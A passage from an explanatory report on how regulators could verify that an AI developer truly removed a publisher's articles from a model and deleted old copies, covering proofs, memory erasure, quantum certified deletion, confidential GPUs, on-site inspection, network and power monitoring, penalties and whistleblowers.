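A developer with this system could commit to the unlearned model alone and use it to prove a high loss on all 200 of the newspaper's articles. The proof would be valid, the audit score would be close to 1, and a black-box test would probably find little. The newspaper could not tell that a model trained on its articles was still producing the answers. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that someone who stole or otherwise obtained the weights could exploit the gap to extract exactly the data people had asked to delete, so they advise against using the method for models with downloadable weights.

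Proofs for individual answers would probably expose a developer that served the original model in place of the unlearned one. The developer would have to show that the unlearned model produced each answer from a seed the developer hadn't chosen, but the original model would often have picked different words. A proof that checks only one token, or tolerates errors in half the tokens, could miss the substitution.

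The regulator should therefore require a commitment to the whole service, including every model that can draft, filter or replace an answer, the hidden instructions, and the rules for routing queries and choosing words. Honest products can have several such parts, as Claude Fable 5 does when it passes some queries to a weaker model. Song's scheme commits the developer to its weights, hidden instructions and rule for choosing words, but leaves other models, such as external filters, to separate commitments. A full list for GapVeil would have to name the original model as the one that drafts the answers, so the regulator could refuse to accept the service as evidence of removal.

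## Checking for retained copies with hardware and inspection

Suppose the developer has proved that it retrained without the newspaper's 200 articles and shown that its public service runs the new model. It may still have a copy of the old one. With 8 billion weights, the old model is a 16-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick and crosses a 100-gigabit network link in little more than a second.

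No ordinary software proof can show that every copy of a file is gone. A developer with a spare copy can run any computation that a developer without one can run, so it can produce the same proofs. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares the problem to returning a locked safe. Someone who never had the key gives up the contents by returning the safe, whereas anyone returning a file may have copied it first. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) points out that a deletion certificate for ordinary data can show at most that one copy is gone.

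The two partial exceptions are devices with no room for a copy and cases where the laws of physics prevent copying.

### Filling a device's memory

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the first exception back to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik, which makes a device overwrite everything it holds. Suppose a device has exactly 8 kilobytes of memory, one of which holds a patient's record. The verifier sends 8 kilobytes of fresh random data and asks for a hash that depends on all of it. The last part of the data is the key for the hash, so the device can't start calculating until it has stored the rest.

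To keep the record, the device would have to discard a kilobyte of the random data, which it can't compress. It would then have to guess the 8,192 missing bits, with one chance in 2⁸¹⁹² of getting them all right. The program that runs the protocol also takes up some memory, which the protocol can't erase.

Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven such protocols on three cheap microcontrollers, using a laptop as the verifier. With Perito and Tsudik's protocol, erasing 2 kilobytes took 2.4 to 2.9 seconds on two of the devices, and erasing 8 kilobytes took 23.2 seconds on the third. Sending the data by Bluetooth took most of that time. Another protocol sends only a short random value, from which the device calculates enough data to fill its memory. It erased the same 8 kilobytes in 1.9 seconds, but its computing time grows with the square of the memory size.

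Perito and Tsudik's method would be fast enough to use in a data centre. At 100 gigabits a second, filling a petabyte of drives with random data would take about 22 hours. Isolating the drives is harder. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can easily defeat most memory-erasure protocols if another machine can do the work for it. Their own protocols time the device's answers, so they only require outside help to be slow. With 71 timed exchanges, one of these protocols can show that a device has erased 90 percent of an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheating device passes. If a tenth of a petabyte went unchecked, it could hold over 6,000 copies of the old model.

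The developer could also copy the old model to another drive the day before the test. Proofs of erasure are therefore useful for a known machine that someone has kept isolated, such as a server at a neutral facility, but they can't show that a company has no other drives.

### Data that nobody can copy

The second exception uses quantum particles. A particle can carry a bit written in one of two ways, and anyone who reads it the wrong way gets a random answer and destroys the bit. Nobody can perfectly copy a particle in an unknown state.

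In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender writes some bits the first way, to lock the message, and others the second way, as checks, without telling the recipient which are which. To delete the message, the recipient reads every particle the second way, which gives the correct check bits and destroys the others. The results are the deletion certificate. A recipient who first read every particle the first way, to save the bits that lock the message, would get each check bit right only half the time. With 20 check bits, such a recipient's certificate would pass about once in a million attempts.

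The guarantee holds only if the recipient certifies the deletion before getting the key to the message. To train on an article in the usual way, a developer has to decrypt it, and can then save it as ordinary text. The method also can't be applied to existing weights, because they are already ordinary data.

*Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several kinds of encryption, including one that allows calculations on encrypted data. It also reduces the number of particles needed for long messages to little more than one per bit. Even at that rate, a 16-gigabyte model would need about 128 billion particles, and someone would have to keep them intact for as long as the model was in use.

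### Unlearning inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can't search for copies either, but it can show that a particular machine carried out the removal. Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, run SISA, the method that retrains only the affected parts of a model, inside an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor. The enclave keeps a compact list of fingerprints of the records that the developer may use. After a deletion request, it does the following:

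1. It removes the record's fingerprint from the list and discards every partial model that depended on the record.
2. It retrains those models on the remaining data and signs a statement linking the result to the new list.
3. It signs the model's later answers, to show that they came from the retrained version.

A second enclave can check the answers so that the data owner doesn't have to. Weng and colleagues tested the system on a two-layer network and one shard of 56,073 shopping records. The extra bookkeeping took up about 3 megabytes. The common version of the hardware gave programs only about 94 megabytes of protected memory, and the old model in the running case is about 170 times the size of that memory.

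They leave retained copies out of the problem on the grounds that storage costs money. This is a weak reason for a language model, because storing 16 gigabytes costs almost nothing compared with retraining.

Newer hardware could offer more protection if the developer used it from the start. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that the chip encrypts an enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything written to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. If the developer had trained the old model entirely in such enclaves, with code that never released the weights, shutting down the enclaves would make every stored copy unreadable.

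The verifier would have to approve that code before training began. The developer would also want a backup of the keys, since a power cut could otherwise destroy a valuable model. The verifier would then have to find out what had happened to the backup. Chung and colleagues add that encrypted data may become readable later if a key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

### What confidential computing costs

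Recent Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) have a confidential mode that extends this protection to AI workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 1 percent on one well-configured GPU. For training on eight GPUs, it reports 10 to 13 percent, because they must encrypt the data they send each other. At the eight-GPU rate, a 30-day training run would take three or four days longer, which is a far smaller burden than any cryptographic proof of training.

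A poor configuration can be much slower. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that the GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed, but data queue up on the way to it from the main processor. The same software for serving language models lost about 10 percent of its performance on one Blackwell GPU and 26 percent on a much faster one.

Published tests remain small by the standards of frontier models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers models with 7 and 30 billion weights, each served from one GPU. Trask and colleagues used a single GPU to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential safety questions and left multi-machine clusters to future work.

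The test was designed to keep the questions secret from Google and the weights secret from the evaluator, the non-profit AVERI. This protection depends on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not colluding. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the attestation. AVERI also knew and accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code. That may be good enough for a cooperative test, but a regulator who suspects a developer of keeping the old model should use hardware in a third party's building and verify the attestation independently.

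In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) combines trusted hardware with physical inspection because he expects most physical attacks on a chip's attestation to leave damage that an inspector could find.

### A neutral facility

Shavit's proposal is meant to let governments check that nobody is breaking agreed rules on large training runs. It works roughly as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory to the developer's storage and records a hash of them.
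2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints, but at first gives the verifier only hashes of it.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the recorded hashes and look for tampering.
4. The developer brings the original records to a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster checks the records against the hashes, re-runs parts of the training and reports only whether the checks passed.

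Such a facility could run many of the tests that a verifier can't run without the weights. It could search the training data for near-copies of the newspaper's articles, measure the old and new models' losses on those articles, and run relearning tests with settings that the developer hadn't chosen. The newspaper would get the results without seeing anyone else's documents.

But the developer would have to keep the old model and the deleted articles until the checks were over, because the facility can't compare a new model with one that no longer exists. A removal order should therefore set one deadline for the developer to take the old material out of service and hand it over, and a second, after the checks, for the facility to erase it. A proof of erasure would suit the second step, since the facility's machines are known and isolated.

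The snapshots could also help to find an old model that is still running. Shavit suggests that inspectors could check snapshots from chips that answer users' questions as well as those used for training. If the developer couldn't produce the weights behind a hash, or if they matched the old model, it would have some explaining to do. Suppose a share *q* of its chips run the old model for *T* days, and each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one snapshot of the old model, inspectors need to examine about this many chips:

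log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × T)))

A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in a month. If 1,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips run the old model throughout that month, inspecting 242 chips gives a 90 percent chance of detecting the model. If only one chip runs it, inspectors would need to examine about 95,000 chips for the same chance. A copy that nobody runs leaves no snapshots.

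Shavit also suggests that developers who don't want inspectors on site could send the chips to a neutral location after removing sensitive parts such as storage. That makes sense for checking how someone has used a chip, but a regulator looking for retained copies would want to examine the storage first. He acknowledges that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, which his system doesn't monitor.

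### Watching a data centre from outside

Other proposals check activity in a data centre without relying on its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. The device would hash all traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the developer to take the original data to a secure facility for checking.

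Of the monitoring proposals here, this one applies most directly to copies, because a transfer of the old weights over the network would have to appear in the hashed traffic. The device would work only if someone installed it before the old model existed and made sure that nothing left by another route, including on a drive carried out by an employee. Nobody has built it yet. Some data could also leave hidden in the model's ordinary answers, which Cankaya and colleagues consider the main unsolved problem.

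Electricity use provides rougher evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current drawn by a GPU and trained a monitor to recognise permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 attempts to hide training among ordinary queries, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so a regulator would need a way to filter them. The monitor could help to catch a developer secretly retraining a forbidden ability into its model. However, it wasn't designed to tell one model from another when both are answering questions, and it can't detect a copy stored on a disconnected drive, which draws no current.

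*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines ideas like these into six layers of verification. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but think the human layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

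All six are meant to oversee the use of thousands of chips over several months. Storing one old model takes almost no computing power, so a developer could comply with every limit on chip use and still have it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that an inspector may easily confirm that a data centre is secure enough to prevent the theft of chips, but that weights need much stronger protection, which is harder to verify.

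### Inspectors inside the company

Someone working inside the company can look for anything the developer didn't bring to a neutral facility, which can examine only what it is given. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If it became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

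For a removal order, an evaluator's access to storage and staff would matter as much as access to the model. The evaluator could compare the company's list of drives with its purchase records, read logs of who had downloaded the old weights, and ask engineers where they normally keep checkpoints. Restoring a randomly chosen backup would test whether the company's deletion routine reaches its backups. The evaluator could still miss a copy that someone had deliberately taken home.

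The search has to cover more than the final model. In the running case, a developer that saved its weights every 1,000 steps would have 100 checkpoints. Deleting only the final model would leave 99 earlier versions, which also need removing because typically even the first would already reflect at least one of the newspaper's articles. Cloud companies, outside testers or business partners may hold further copies. Routine backups can also bring deleted files back months later unless the files are deleted from the backups too.

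Models derived from the old one are harder to deal with, because they are separate products that the company may want to keep. In the one-weight example, suppose the developer had already trained the old weight of 2.5 on a new record with the value 3, again moving halfway. The derived model's weight would be 2.75, whereas the same training starting from the retrained weight of 2 would give 2.5. Deleting the old model would therefore leave record A's influence in the derived model.

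A derived model can also start from fresh random weights and learn from the old model's answers. Its training data might then contain passages from the newspaper's articles even though the developer never gave it the articles. The regulator should require a family tree that lists a commitment to each model's weights, the model it started from and any model that generated part of its training data. The order should specify whether the developer must delete, retrain or test each descendant. Replay checks could show whether a model began with its listed starting weights.

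### Penalties and whistleblowers

When no search can be complete, the regulator also has to make the expected penalty for keeping a copy larger than the gain. If secretly keeping the old model saves a developer $50 million and the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, the fine would have to exceed $250 million. The threat of prosecution for a false sworn statement also deters less when discovery is unlikely.

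Penalties for missing evidence are easier to enforce, because the regulator doesn't have to find the copy. Shavit compares his system to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. An order could make an unexplained gap in the storage records or a missing chip log a violation in its own right. Penalties should be lighter for a company that finds a forgotten backup and reports it promptly, or employees will have a reason to keep quiet about honest mistakes.

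Employees may be the best source of information about a hidden copy. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as fairly simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about the old model has a 10 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 65 percent, but with only two it is 19 percent.

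An old model that still serves customers needs engineers to run it, so quite a few people are likely to know about it, whereas a single person can keep a file of the weights on a drive. A regulator could raise the chance of hearing about a retained copy by protecting and rewarding people who come forward, and by separately interviewing the engineers who had access to the old weights. Baker and colleagues caution that interviews work only if people can't lie undetected.
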